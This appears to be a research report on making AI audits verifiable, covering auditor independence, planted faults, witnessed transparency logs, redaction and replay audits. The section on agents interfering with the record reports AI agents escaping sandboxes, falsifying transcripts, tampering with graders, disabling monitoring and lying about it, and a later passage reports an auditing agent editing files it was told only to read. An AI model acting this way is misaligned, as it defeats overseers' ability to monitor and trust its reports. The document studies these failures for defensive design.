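Real auditors are rarely so independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth: n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of auditors and r is the correlation between their misses. With r at 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 opinions and ten are worth 1.8, and adding more never brings the total above two. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. One auditor that uses a different kind of model, or a person who repeats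 the check by hand, may therefore add more than several copies of the same AI. The formula covers honest mistakes, but auditors who all want the same client's business may also drop the same finding on purpose.

A right to publish helps when the operator is the one removing findings. Every audit contract could require a statement about undisclosed removals, like the one METR's investigators made about OpenAI, so readers would notice if it were missing.

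Dissent within the audit team matters too, since the person who found the chair payment may not be the one who signs the report. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. An audit firm could also let any team member attach a signed objection that neither the firm nor the client can remove.

### Planting faults

A reviewer can also test the auditor by planting violations. Suppose a regulator secretly adds ten invented violations to the records before the auditor receives them. An auditor that drops a fifth of its findings at random will still report all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is the same chance of going undetected as in the back-check example.

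If an auditor reports all ten faults that a regulator planted, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the auditor drops fewer than 26% of such faults. In general, when the auditor reports all n planted faults, the 95% upper limit on its drop rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To bring that limit below 5%, the regulator would need to plant 59 faults, and the auditor would have to report them all.

Planted faults also have to look real. An invented payment would be easy to spot if it appeared in the agent's log but not on the bank statement, so the regulator would need the bank's help. The regulator could create a more convincing fault by having a cooperating supplier send a real invoice for goods it never delivered and seeing whether the agent pays it.

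#### Auditors that drop findings selectively

An auditor protecting a client will choose which findings to drop. It might report every small mismatch and suppress only the payments that would embarrass the directors. If all ten planted faults are small mismatches, it will pass every time. The regulator can plant some embarrassing payments too, but it has to guess what the client most wants to hide.

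The operator can defeat the test more simply by telling a dishonest auditor which violations it doesn't recognise, since it knows which purchases it really made. The auditor then reports those violations and leaves out the chair purchase. Invented records therefore work best against an auditor acting alone. The supplier's invoice is harder to recognise as a test because the operator really did receive it.

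#### Misses that are honest mistakes

An auditor that fails the test may just be bad at its job. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in their files, and the agent failed to report 32.4% of these defects even in runs where it had covered every file. An honest auditor with that miss rate would report all ten planted faults only about 2% of the time (0.676¹⁰), so it would fail the test more often than a skilled auditor that deliberately dropped a fifth of its findings.

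Agents could cover a file without reading all of it, which explains some of the misses. When an agent had seen every line needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects.

A findings register can help explain why a report omits a planted fault. If the fault is in the register but not in the report, someone removed it. If it isn't in the register but the log shows the auditor opened the relevant files, the auditor either overlooked it or decided not to write it down. A regulator may not need to know which of these happened before it stops relying on that auditor, but it would need to know before punishing anyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that audit reports state how small a fault the auditor can detect and how often it raises false alarms, if anyone has measured this. A reader could then judge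 how far to trust a clean report.

### Findings nobody wrote down

If the auditor notices the chair payment, calls the client from her own phone and never registers it, the plan, the count of runs and the register will be the same as if she had overlooked it. Zhao's argument about the agent also applies to the auditor.

A second auditor can still find the payment by comparing the invoice with the warehouse receipt. This wouldn't prove that the first auditor hid anything, but the reviewer would learn about the 20 missing chairs, which is what a customer mostly cares about. A second auditor can't recover some findings this way because they depend on something that happened once, such as a remark in an interview or the behaviour of a model that the operator has since deleted. If the only person who noticed it keeps quiet, no later audit can find it.

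## What if the log itself is compromised?

A log protects the chair finding only if nobody can remove the finding from it. Suppose another organisation runs the log, and by 3 April the auditor has registered seven findings there, the last of which is the chair payment. The client might pay that organisation to delete the seventh entry, or an intruder might take over its servers and delete it.

### Five ways to attack a log

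The simplest attack is to delete an entry. The log operator removes the chair finding, rebuilds the Merkle tree from the other six entries and signs a new checkpoint. Anyone who kept the checkpoint from 3 April can detect this, because the log operator can't produce a valid consistency proof from the old tree to the new one. A customer who first looks at the log in June has no old checkpoint, and the new tree will pass every test she can run. The auditor's receipt would also expose the deletion, but an auditor who wants the finding gone won't show anyone the receipt.

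In a rollback, the log operator restores the log as it stood on 2 April, when it had six entries. The old checkpoint and its signature are genuine, so Merkle proofs reveal the rollback only to someone who has already seen a later checkpoint.

An intruder who steals the log's signing key can build a six-entry tree on his own computer, without accessing the log, and sign its checkpoint. The signature will be as valid as the log operator's.

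In a split view, the log operator keeps two trees and shows seven findings to the regulator and six to the customer. The operator only appends to each tree, so each reader's consistency proofs pass. The two signed checkpoints together would prove the fraud, but neither reader has both. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) says readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

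The log operator can also refuse the chair finding when the auditor submits it. Merkle proofs cover only the entries in the tree, so they can't reveal a refusal. Certificate Transparency logs give each submitter a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the log misses the deadline, the submitter can use the promise as evidence. Sigsum, a free-software project for logging signed hashes, decided against such promises, so a submitter has to wait until the entry is in the tree. Neither approach helps if the log doesn't respond. The audit contract should therefore name a second log, which would also stop a dishonest auditor from blaming the first one for a missing finding.

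### How a witness works

A witness is an outside party that remembers a log's last checkpoint, so that a reader who arrives later doesn't need to have kept one. *Witness* (2025), the documentation for an open-source program that does this job, describes the routine. Suppose a witness last signed the checkpoint of a four-entry log with top hash p, and the log has since grown to eight entries:

1. The log operator sends the witness the new checkpoint, with top hash r, and a consistency proof. As in the earlier eight-entry example, the proof is the single hash q.
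2. The witness looks up the one checkpoint it has stored for this log and computes H(p, q).
3. If the result equals r, the log has only grown. The witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and adds its own signature. If the result is different, the witness refuses to sign.
4. The log operator collects signatures from several witnesses and attaches them to its receipts.
5. The reviewer accepts a receipt only if its inclusion proof leads to a checkpoint that enough of the witnesses on her list have signed. The number she demands is the quorum.

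After a deletion, the log operator would have to ask the witnesses to sign a tree that doesn't extend the last one they signed, and honest witnesses would refuse. They would also refuse to sign it for a thief who had the log's key. The operator could still show the customer the real six-entry checkpoint from 2 April, with its valid signatures, so the reviewer also has to check the date. In an early version of Sigsum's design, witnesses ask for a new checkpoint at least once a minute and won't sign one that is more than five minutes old. A customer who gets the April checkpoint in June therefore has good reason to reject it.

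Sigsum is designed for an attacker who controls the log's key and servers as well as the key of whoever submits the entries. Such an attacker can at worst stop the service, unless he also controls more than a set number of witnesses. In an audit, he might be a thief who has both the auditor's key and the log's. He could sign a false report in the auditor's name, but reviewers would reject it unless it was in the public log, where the real auditor could find it. Someone must still check the log for such reports, which Sigsum calls an often overlooked step.

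Witnesses don't read the entries, so they would countersign a log full of false findings. They also can't make a log accept an entry. A new witness may have to take its first checkpoint from the log on trust, in which case it can't rule out that the log operator changed earlier entries.

### The quorum condition

Suppose all reviewers use the same list of n witnesses and require k signatures. A split view needs k signatures on one history and k on another that conflicts with it. Those 2k signatures come from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both histories. An honest witness never signs both, because neither history extends the other. The log operator therefore has to corrupt at least 2k − n witnesses.

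With five witnesses and a quorum of four, two conflicting histories need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses must sign both, and corrupting two is not enough. With a quorum of two, the histories need only four signatures, and the log operator doesn't have to corrupt anyone. It can show one history to two honest witnesses and the other to two more, so a quorum must be more than half of the witnesses.

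A higher quorum makes the log less available. If the quorum is four out of five and two witnesses are offline, nobody can get a valid receipt until one of them returns. Two corrupt witnesses could cause the same stoppage on purpose, though they couldn't falsify anything. The table assumes that each of the five witnesses is online 99% of the time and that they fail independently.

| Quorum | Witnesses the attacker must corrupt | Witnesses that can be offline | Expected time without a quorum |
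|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 minutes a year |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 8.6 hours a year |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 18 days a year |

For a findings register, four out of five witnesses looks like a good choice. An auditor who can't get a receipt in the evening can try again in the morning, and reviewers can check existing receipts without contacting the log or the witnesses. But a customer who wants to count the auditor's entries still has to read the log, so somebody has to keep it online.

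The formula fails if the customer and the regulator use different lists of witnesses, because the log operator could then satisfy each list separately. It also counts an honest witness that has lost its records as corrupt. If a witness's disk fails and it restarts from whatever checkpoint the log sends, it may sign a history that conflicts with one it signed before.

### Who runs the witnesses

Several organisations run witnesses today, but they are less independent than the formula requires. The first sizeable network used OmniWitness, a program from TrustFabric, the Google team that maintains Google's Certificate Transparency logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the network covered the logs of Sigsum and Sigstore, as well as logs for Android and for packages in the Go programming language. TrustFabric then built ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device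 that volunteers can plug in, and placed fifteen with custodians. The post acknowledges that all fifteen rely on TrustFabric's reputation. If the team made a mistake or came under pressure, all fifteen devices could fail together, so a cautious reviewer would count them as one witness.

Google also lists witnesses that run in its cloud, but these are for development and staging (the last trial stage before normal service), and it is still preparing one for production. Two smaller operators have staging witnesses too. Geomys, which maintains open-source log software, runs one, and *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that it is fairly likely to run into bugs. The network company IPng Networks runs the other as part of a set that it provides as a courtesy, as its *Certificate Transparency* explains.

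Sigsum has gone further and published a standard list for production use. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, says the list has two logs and three witnesses, operated by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg notes that all three companies have the same parent company and says future lists should include more independent witnesses. One of Sigsum's test lists requires two signatures out of three, for reliability. By the formula, a log operator would need to corrupt only one of those three witnesses.

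Sigstore runs Rekor, a public log in which software developers record their signatures. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version that would soon have built-in witnessing. Sigstore has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future, because the new one would break some existing software. Version 2 is running, but developers must opt in, so built-in witnessing would not cover everyone who uses the log.

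An auditor could start now by submitting hashes of findings to Sigsum's existing logs, which accept the hash of any document from anyone who controls a web domain. The reviewer would then be relying on one Swedish parent company, which presumably has no stake in the findings. That would already be a big improvement on a log that the operator or the auditor runs.

### Gossip, blockchains and write-once storage

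Readers can also look for split views by comparing checkpoints, which designers call gossip. In an audit, the customer could simply email her checkpoint to the regulator. If their checkpoints give different top hashes for the same number of entries, the log operator's signatures on both show that it signed two conflicting histories. This method takes little effort and needs no appointed witnesses. But the customer has to find someone who saw the other history, and she may discover the split only after she has relied on the report. Sigsum's designers preferred witnesses because a witness checks the log before any reader accepts a receipt.

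A blockchain can do the witnesses' job. Zhou (2024), in *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, worries that a government could order every witness to cooperate, or that an attacker could cut a reader off from the honest ones. A quorum protects only against the second threat, because a reader who can't get enough signatures will reject the receipt. Zhou's prototype is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. It accepts a new checkpoint from Sigstore's log only if the log operator has signed it and a consistency proof links it to the previous one. The prototype runs on Scroll, a network that reports its results to Ethereum, because Scroll was 20 to 100 times cheaper than Ethereum at the time.

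The reviewer then has to trust Ethereum's validators, the computers that agree on what the blockchain contains. There were about 1.06 million of them in August 2024, although one company can run many. She also has to trust Scroll's proofs, the contract's code and the software on her own computer that reads the chain. Somebody must also keep submitting checkpoints, because the contract can't protect entries that no checkpoint covers. Five ordinary witnesses are probably enough for a log about office chairs, but a reviewer who fears interference by a government has a better reason to pay for the blockchain.

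Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. It protects well against an intruder or an agent that gets into the log's servers. It doesn't prevent a split view, because a log operator can write two sets of files and never change either. The reviewer also has to trust the storage company and whoever set the date. Write-once storage is mainly useful for preserving the findings themselves, because hashes and witnesses can't restore lost findings.

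### Twenty-three failures

Certificate Transparency has the longest record of real faults. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 faults between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Ayer works on Cert Spotter, which monitors these logs.

| What the log did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 |
| Added certificates late | 5 |
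| Went offline for several days | 5 |
| Signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 |
| Served an inconsistent entry | 1 |
| Had its signing key compromised | 1 |

Only one of the 23 came from a security breach. Most were ordinary engineering faults, such as a database that couldn't keep up, and Ayer attributes two to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory. A reviewer who finds an inconsistency in a log should therefore stop relying on the log but shouldn't assume fraud.

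#### An accidental rollback

The security company Venafi accidentally rolled back its log on 28 February 2017. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported the fault to a public mailing list, and Venafi later posted a timeline. (An STH, or signed tree head, is an older name for a checkpoint.) An outage at Amazon's storage service stopped the log's backups at 17:38, but the log kept accepting certificates. At 18:42 it signed a correct checkpoint for 90,167 entries. Amazon's systems then shut down the machine, and its replacement loaded the last good backup, from 17:36. At 22:22 the log signed a checkpoint for only 90,161 entries.

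Venafi noticed within minutes and took the machine offline, but nine monitors had already received the false checkpoint. Ayer had kept earlier entries and found that one position in the log now held a different certificate.

People on the list disagreed about whether the log could continue. Ben Laurie of Google thought it might, if Venafi could show that every certificate it had accepted was now in the log. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome's policy, answered that a dishonest operator in the same position could have accepted one more certificate between the two checkpoints and dropped it without anyone else knowing. Ayer added that an operator can't take back a signed checkpoint, so every monitor that saw this one would keep raising the alarm. Sleevi's argument also applies to a findings register, where the dropped entry could be the chair payment.

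Witnesses would have made this accident much less serious. Any witness that had signed the 18:42 checkpoint would have refused to sign the smaller one, and reviewers who demanded a quorum would never have accepted the smaller checkpoint. Venafi could have loaded the right data and resumed after a few hours in which it issued no new receipts. Without witnesses, such a fault is permanent. When another log signed inconsistent checkpoints three years later, *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020) advised its operator to rebuild it with a new key.

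#### A key that may have been stolen

In May 2020 an intruder used newly published flaws in server-management software to break into a log run by DigiCert, a certificate authority, and may have taken the log's signing key. DigiCert stopped the log from accepting entries on 3 May and said that its three other logs ran on separate systems (DigiCert, 2020). O'Brien (2020) announced in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome would retire the log, explaining that Chrome treats nearly all log failures as deliberate because it can't tell accidents from deliberate misconduct.

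No website lost its certificate, because Chrome already required promises from more than one log. An auditor can get the same protection by registering every finding in two logs run by different operators. A reader of the announcement noticed that Chrome would still accept promises made during a period of about 24 hours when the intruder might have had the key. This did no harm, because each certificate also had a promise from another log. A findings register with only one log would need witnesses' signatures or outside timestamps to show which entries came before the break-in.

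#### Faults that nobody noticed at first

Some faults last for months. In March 2022, *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) reported that a log had been dating a few entries days or weeks too late, and traced the fault to a database move the previous December. Wrong dates would matter in a findings register because the date shows whether the auditor recorded a violation before or after talking to the client. In 2025, an overloaded database lost entries from another DigiCert log, and *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) recommended retiring the log.

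Ayer suggests that log operators issue a receipt only after the new checkpoint is safely stored, keep entries in files that never change, and use software that catches configuration mistakes. Ayer estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

The reviewer's own software can fail too. In January 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) described a flaw in Cosign, the program that many developers use to check entries in Sigstore's log. Under certain conditions, Cosign would accept a log entry for a different document. A dishonest auditor could have used such a flaw to pass off an unregistered report as registered. For an important audit, the receipt is worth checking with a second program written by different developers.

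### When agents interfere with the record

Certificate logs mostly fail by accident, but AI agents have deliberately attacked the systems that record and grade their work. The best-documented case is the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and got into parts of OpenAI's research systems.

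Some agents believed a grading program would check their transcripts, so they falsified parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could misreport actions as they happened, but by 13 July had no way to change existing entries. Witnesses only protect entries from later changes, so exposing entries that were false when written would take a second writer recording the same actions.

Agents also tampered with OpenAI's automated grading systems to hide their cheating, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. OpenAI said the tampering didn't affect the records those systems reviewed. On 19 July, in two separate incidents, agents broke into more of the company's infrastructure. An operator whose agents can do this can't safely keep the only copy of its log on the same network.

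OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the July break-in but didn't act on it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams had in late May seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the managers who handled an outage in early July didn't know the board existed. They had the affected server rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the evaluations. Agents soon set up another board. OpenAI could later date the first message to 12 May, so some record of the original board must have survived.

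#### The October disclosures

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened its monitoring during routine programming work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent stopped safety alerts from going out. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). In the second, an agent removed the monitor from a program and then told its user that it hadn't.

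Both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay on, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. Neither seems to have been hiding an attack. OpenAI said the behavior might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The motive makes little difference to an auditor, who would be missing the same findings either way. After the second case, the program would have run without a monitor, so the log would have contained no monitor findings from then on.

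OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer, which checks its coding agents' actions, to block attempts to turn off monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that each type of work has adequate monitoring, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't. These are sensible repairs, but outsiders can't verify that they are in place.

An outside log could give the reviewer some evidence of her own. If the monitor had to register a short entry every minute, even when it had found nothing, removing the monitor would leave a gap that anyone could see. An agent could fake these entries if it could reach the monitor's signing key, so the key would have to be on a machine the agent can't use. The log could also send alerts directly to someone outside the company, so an agent couldn't stop every alert by silencing the internal ones.

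## Can an edited or dishonest report be told from a fair one?

Even if a log preserves all seven March findings, the report about them can still mislead readers. The operator may have persuaded the auditor to soften the wording, or the auditor may have described the chair payment accurately and then called it unimportant.

The auditor's signature exposes any edit made after signing, but it doesn't show how the auditor arrived at the text. An auditor could draft "seven violations, one serious", change it to "seven minor discrepancies" after a call from the client, and then sign the softened version.

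### What happens to a draft

The audited party has a legitimate reason to see a draft, because auditors make mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors question researchers about their AI systems' work, then send them the draft report and give them a fixed period to request corrections. The auditors respond to the requests before publishing. Researchers who still disagree can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that an appeal doesn't give researchers extra time to study.

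The auditors would keep their preparation notes, reports and meeting records in tamper-proof storage. The proposal doesn't explicitly include drafts or correction requests, and without both, a reviewer couldn't see what the comments changed. No AI company has tried the scheme yet.

Companies have had varying control over what evaluators publish about them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with several AI companies, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. It made only small edits for accuracy or to add information. But, as in the Hugging Face investigation, METR's need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it contested, and it acknowledges that it sometimes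 refrained from making an unflattering claim.

#### Keeping every version

Publishing a report's earlier versions lets readers judge the edits. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, each with an appendix on the differences between them.

An auditor could go further and register every version of a report in a public log, starting with the draft written before the operator saw it. The log should also include the operator's comments. If the log contains four versions of the March report and the auditor shows the reviewer only the last, the reviewer can ask for the other three.

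Drafts often contain secrets, so the log would hold only their hashes. It helps to hash each finding separately, together with a random number that changes only when the wording does. If only the seventh finding's hash differs between the first and second versions, anyone can see that the auditor rewrote only that finding, and a regulator can ask to read both wordings.

Versioning can't reveal pressure that came before the first version, unless the auditor had already registered the finding.

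### Eight findings, three of them public

Auditors also have to leave things out of public reports for good reasons, such as protecting a supplier's trade secrets. A Merkle tree lets them do this openly. Suppose the April audit has eight findings, and the auditor can publish only numbers 1, 5 and 6. The auditor joins each finding to its own random number and hashes the result, which gives h1 to h8. The auditor then combines the hashes in pairs, as in the earlier eight-entry log, and signs the top hash r together with the number of findings, eight.

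The public report contains the three findings, their random numbers, and the five hashes h2, h3, h4, h7 and h8. A reader checks it like this:

1. She hashes findings 1, 5 and 6 with their random numbers, which gives her h1, h5 and h6.
2. She now has all eight hashes and combines them in pairs until one is left.
3. She compares the result with the r that the auditor signed.

If they match, the three findings are word for word the ones the auditor committed to, and she can count five more that she isn't allowed to read. The auditor can't present the three as the whole list. If a court later orders the release of finding 7, anyone can check its text against the same r.

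The five hashes take up 160 bytes. The auditor could save 64 bytes by sending only h2, the combined hash of findings 3 and 4, and the combined hash of 7 and 8. The reader would then have to take the number of withheld findings from the signed statement instead of counting them herself. Each finding also needs its own random number. If they all shared one, publishing finding 1 would reveal that number, and a supplier could use it to test guesses about the other seven.

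The same method works for parts of a finding. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) describes Petra, a system for sharing lists of the components in a piece of software. Petra encrypts each confidential field so that only authorised readers can decrypt it. The hash includes a marker that shows whether the field is public or redacted. An audit report could use this method to let everyone read the amount of an overpayment but only a regulator read the supplier's name.

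*Agent Flight Recorder* applies selective disclosure to the agent's own records. It encrypts each event with a separate key, derived from the batch's key and the event's identifier. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those events and checks each one against the Merkle tree. The three keys cannot decrypt the other 997 events. But anyone who obtains a batch's key, for example by subpoena, can decrypt every event in that batch.

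### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A company may have to delete personal data from its logs, and deleting a row would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by leaving the encrypted content out of the row's hash, which covers only the decision to allow or deny the call and a digest (a hash) of the content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry to the chain recording the redaction. The row and its hash remain, so the chain can still be verified.

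An auditor can then prove that the system allowed a certain call on 12 March, but can no longer read its contents. An operator could abuse this by erasing embarrassing content early. The chain records the redaction, so a reviewer can compare its timing with the stated retention period. Designers should also mix a random number into each digest, as in a commitment, and erase it along with the content.

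### Why an honest redaction can still mislead

Suppose the three published April findings are overpayments totaling $900, and the five withheld ones total $140,000. All the proofs pass and the count is correct, but a reader will probably conclude that the agent makes only small mistakes. This can happen without the auditor intending it, because large overpayments are more likely to end up in a legal dispute, which is a common reason for keeping a finding confidential.

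A statement about undisclosed removals, like the one in the Hugging Face report, helps somewhat. METR included one in its risk report too, but also said that the published version lacked some interesting supporting details whose removal it had not considered important enough to flag. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgment of what is important. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR usefully tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Readers then at least know which conclusions they can't check.

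A company can also show only the audits it passed. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a protocol for checking private software in attested hardware, therefore advises reviewers to state which tests they require rather than accept whatever certificates a company presents.

Reviewers can do the same for findings by agreeing on disclosure rules before the audit. A contract could require the auditor to publish the total overpaid and the amount of each overpayment above $10,000, even if the supplier's name stays secret. In the April example, readers would then learn about the $140,000.

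### When the facts are right and the conclusion is wrong

An auditor who wants to please a client can disclose the chair payment and still play it down. The report can say that 20 of the 120 chairs were still on their way when the agent paid, and call this a timing difference of low severity. Every fact in the report is correct, and the signature, the log and the Merkle proofs all pass verification.

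A reviewer is more likely to spot this if the report links every conclusion to its evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain their reasoning for each conclusion and state any reservations. In a comprehension audit, the report would consist of claims about what the researchers understood, each with a reference to the meeting or to the work itself. In the chairs example, the "low severity" rating should come with references to the policy clause that defines severity, the invoice for 120 chairs and the receipt for 100. If the clause says that any payment for undelivered goods is serious, the reviewer can see that the rating is wrong.

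Links to the evidence don't help much if the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full transcripts did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest work.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A reviewer can also have part of the work redone. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a way to do this for fine-tuning, where a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer can't tell from the finished model whether the provider skipped some of the training.

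The provider commits to a record of every training step, regularly saves the complete state of the training, and seals everything at the end. The auditor draws a random sample of steps only after that. For each sampled step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training up to that step, and checks that the result matches the sealed record bit for bit.

In one test, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor drew ten steps to repeat. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the provider had reported that the model's weights did not change, and they did change when the auditor repeated the step. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training.

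The auditor can sample steps evenly or concentrate on those whose records look unusual. Xia and colleagues compared the two methods on a smaller model, using samples large enough to have a 90% chance of including a faulty step.

| Fault | Steps to sample evenly | Steps to sample if concentrating on unusual records | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
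| Wrong learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Concentrating on unusual records made the audit slower to find skipped updates, because their records looked ordinary. The researchers also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider that knows the selection rule can make its false records look ordinary too, so sampling all records evenly seems safer against deliberate cheating.

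A pass shows only that the repeated stretches of training match their records. The method assumes that the auditor isn't colluding with the provider. It also needs matching hardware. The settings that make exact repeats possible slowed the training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

Nobody can rerun the purchasing agent's work from March this way, but a second team can repeat the auditor's. Suppose the auditor seals a verdict on each of the 2,000 payments, and the team then rechecks 100 at random. As with sampled proofs, a single fault is hard to catch. The team has a 64% chance of drawing at least one false verdict if there are 20, but only a 5% chance if the verdict on the chairs is the only false one. A reviewer can improve the odds by having the team recheck all the largest payments as well.

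### When some of the auditors work for the other side

Several auditors examining the same system may outweigh a dishonest one. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of whether a model decides in favour of one group of people more often than another. The auditors, which might be hospitals or employers, each keep their own questions confidential and share only how many they asked about each group and how many got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the overall gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions.

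If some of the auditors secretly work for the platform, the company that runs the model, they can invent whatever counts bring the overall gap closest to zero without querying the model. Nobody can check these counts because the questions are confidential. Discarding unusual counts doesn't solve this, because an honest hospital with unusual patients will report unusual counts too.

The researchers' system, AUDITOPUS, compares each auditor's new report with its earlier ones instead. Each auditor asks 300 questions per round. An honest auditor draws them at random from a fixed set, so its rates stay roughly the same. A colluder has to keep changing its counts to cancel out the honest ones. The system calculates how many standard deviations a new report is from what that auditor's earlier reports predict. It caps this number, S, at 8 and gives the report a weight of 1/(1 + S)². A report that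 is three standard deviations off gets a weight of 1/16. If a colluder jumps from 50% positive decisions to 100% on 150 questions, it is about 12 standard deviations off, so its report gets the minimum weight of 1/81.

The main test had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 colluders. They examined how Llama-3.1-8B guesses people's occupations from their biographies. A fair model could have a gap of up to five percentage points. The model exceeded this limit in all three cases tested, and the table shows how often the audit wrongly passed it.

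| True gap | No defence | Median of the auditors' rates | Average without extreme rates | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 14.8 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 6.3 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All cases | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |

Without a defence, two colluders were enough to get the model passed every time. With AUDITOPUS, the model never passed in the two cases with larger gaps, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were colluding. AUDITOPUS is less effective when a model is just over the limit, because a small shift is enough to change the verdict. With a gap of 6.3 points and 19 colluders, the model passed in 20% of runs.

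These results assume that the colluders work with the platform but not with one another. They also assume that the platform can't recognise the auditors' questions, so it answers them as it would anyone else's, and that someone has approved every auditor beforehand, so a colluder can't join under many names.

The simulated colluders also recalculated their counts every round, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect. A colluder that picked one set of false rates at the start and kept to it would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues reply that it could not then adjust to the honest auditors' reports. But a platform that had already measured its own model's bias could tell its colluders which rates to use, so they might not need to adjust.

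AUDITOPUS also needs many reports from each auditor. A single audit with seven findings gives a reviewer no history to compare it with. A regulator that oversees audit firms for years builds up that history, and could investigate a firm whose findings became milder when it took on a large client.

### An auditor that edited what it was auditing

AI auditors can also change the evidence by accident. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two commercial AI agents audit the code of their own software before a release. They told the agents to review the code without changing it, but one agent edited three source files, including code that enforced a security boundary, while the other was reading the same copy. The second agent noticed that the line counts it had written down no longer matched the file.

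The researchers had saved the original, so they lost nothing. But while the edits were in place, neither agent's findings were reliable. They adopted three rules:

- Each auditor gets its own disposable copy of the version under audit.
- Nobody deletes a copy until the auditor using it has finished. One agent had lost its copy partway through and carried on from what it had already read.
- An auditor's suggested fix counts as a finding, and nobody applies it directly.

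The last rule proved useful in the next round, when the researchers discarded one agent's changes and reproduced its four findings themselves. One of the tests written from the agent's report passed even without the fix, so it could not have detected the fault.

An outside reviewer can ask for hashes of the audited files taken before and after the audit. If the two differ, the auditor has to explain why. Denying the auditor write access to the files is safer still, since an instruction not to edit them evidently isn't enough.

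### Can checking replace judgement?

Audit designers disagree about how far checks like these can go. Some expect that most judgements can be turned into rules that a program applies. Others think some judgement will always be needed, and that the best a reviewer can get is a named person who is accountable for it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues provide evidence for the first view. They built a catalogue of 69 tasks for AI agents in which a fixed program, rather than the agent, decides whether the work is finished. They placed four requirements in a category reserved for those that no program could check. All four turned out to be checkable, and the category is now empty. A rule could likewise settle the severity of the chair payment if the policy defined any payment above $1,000 for undelivered goods as serious.

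But their tests also show how a rule can pass bad work. The researchers found 47 faulty checks in the catalogue, all of which had already passed review. After repairs, the checks rejected all 171 ruined files in the original test set. The researchers then tested 60 bad files of a new kind, which kept their structure but had lost their content, and the checks accepted 14. One check accepted a data-protection agreement that had all the required headings and no text under them. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their system guarantees only that a check took place, not that the work deserved to pass.

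Zhao's method also fixes the rule for a verdict in advance. It leaves out policies whose meaning can't be settled from the fields of a record, such as "The agent treats small suppliers fairly". Zhao hasn't tested the method but describes a test in which someone plants known violations, deletes some of the records, and counts how often auditors reach the right verdict, which can be "undecidable".

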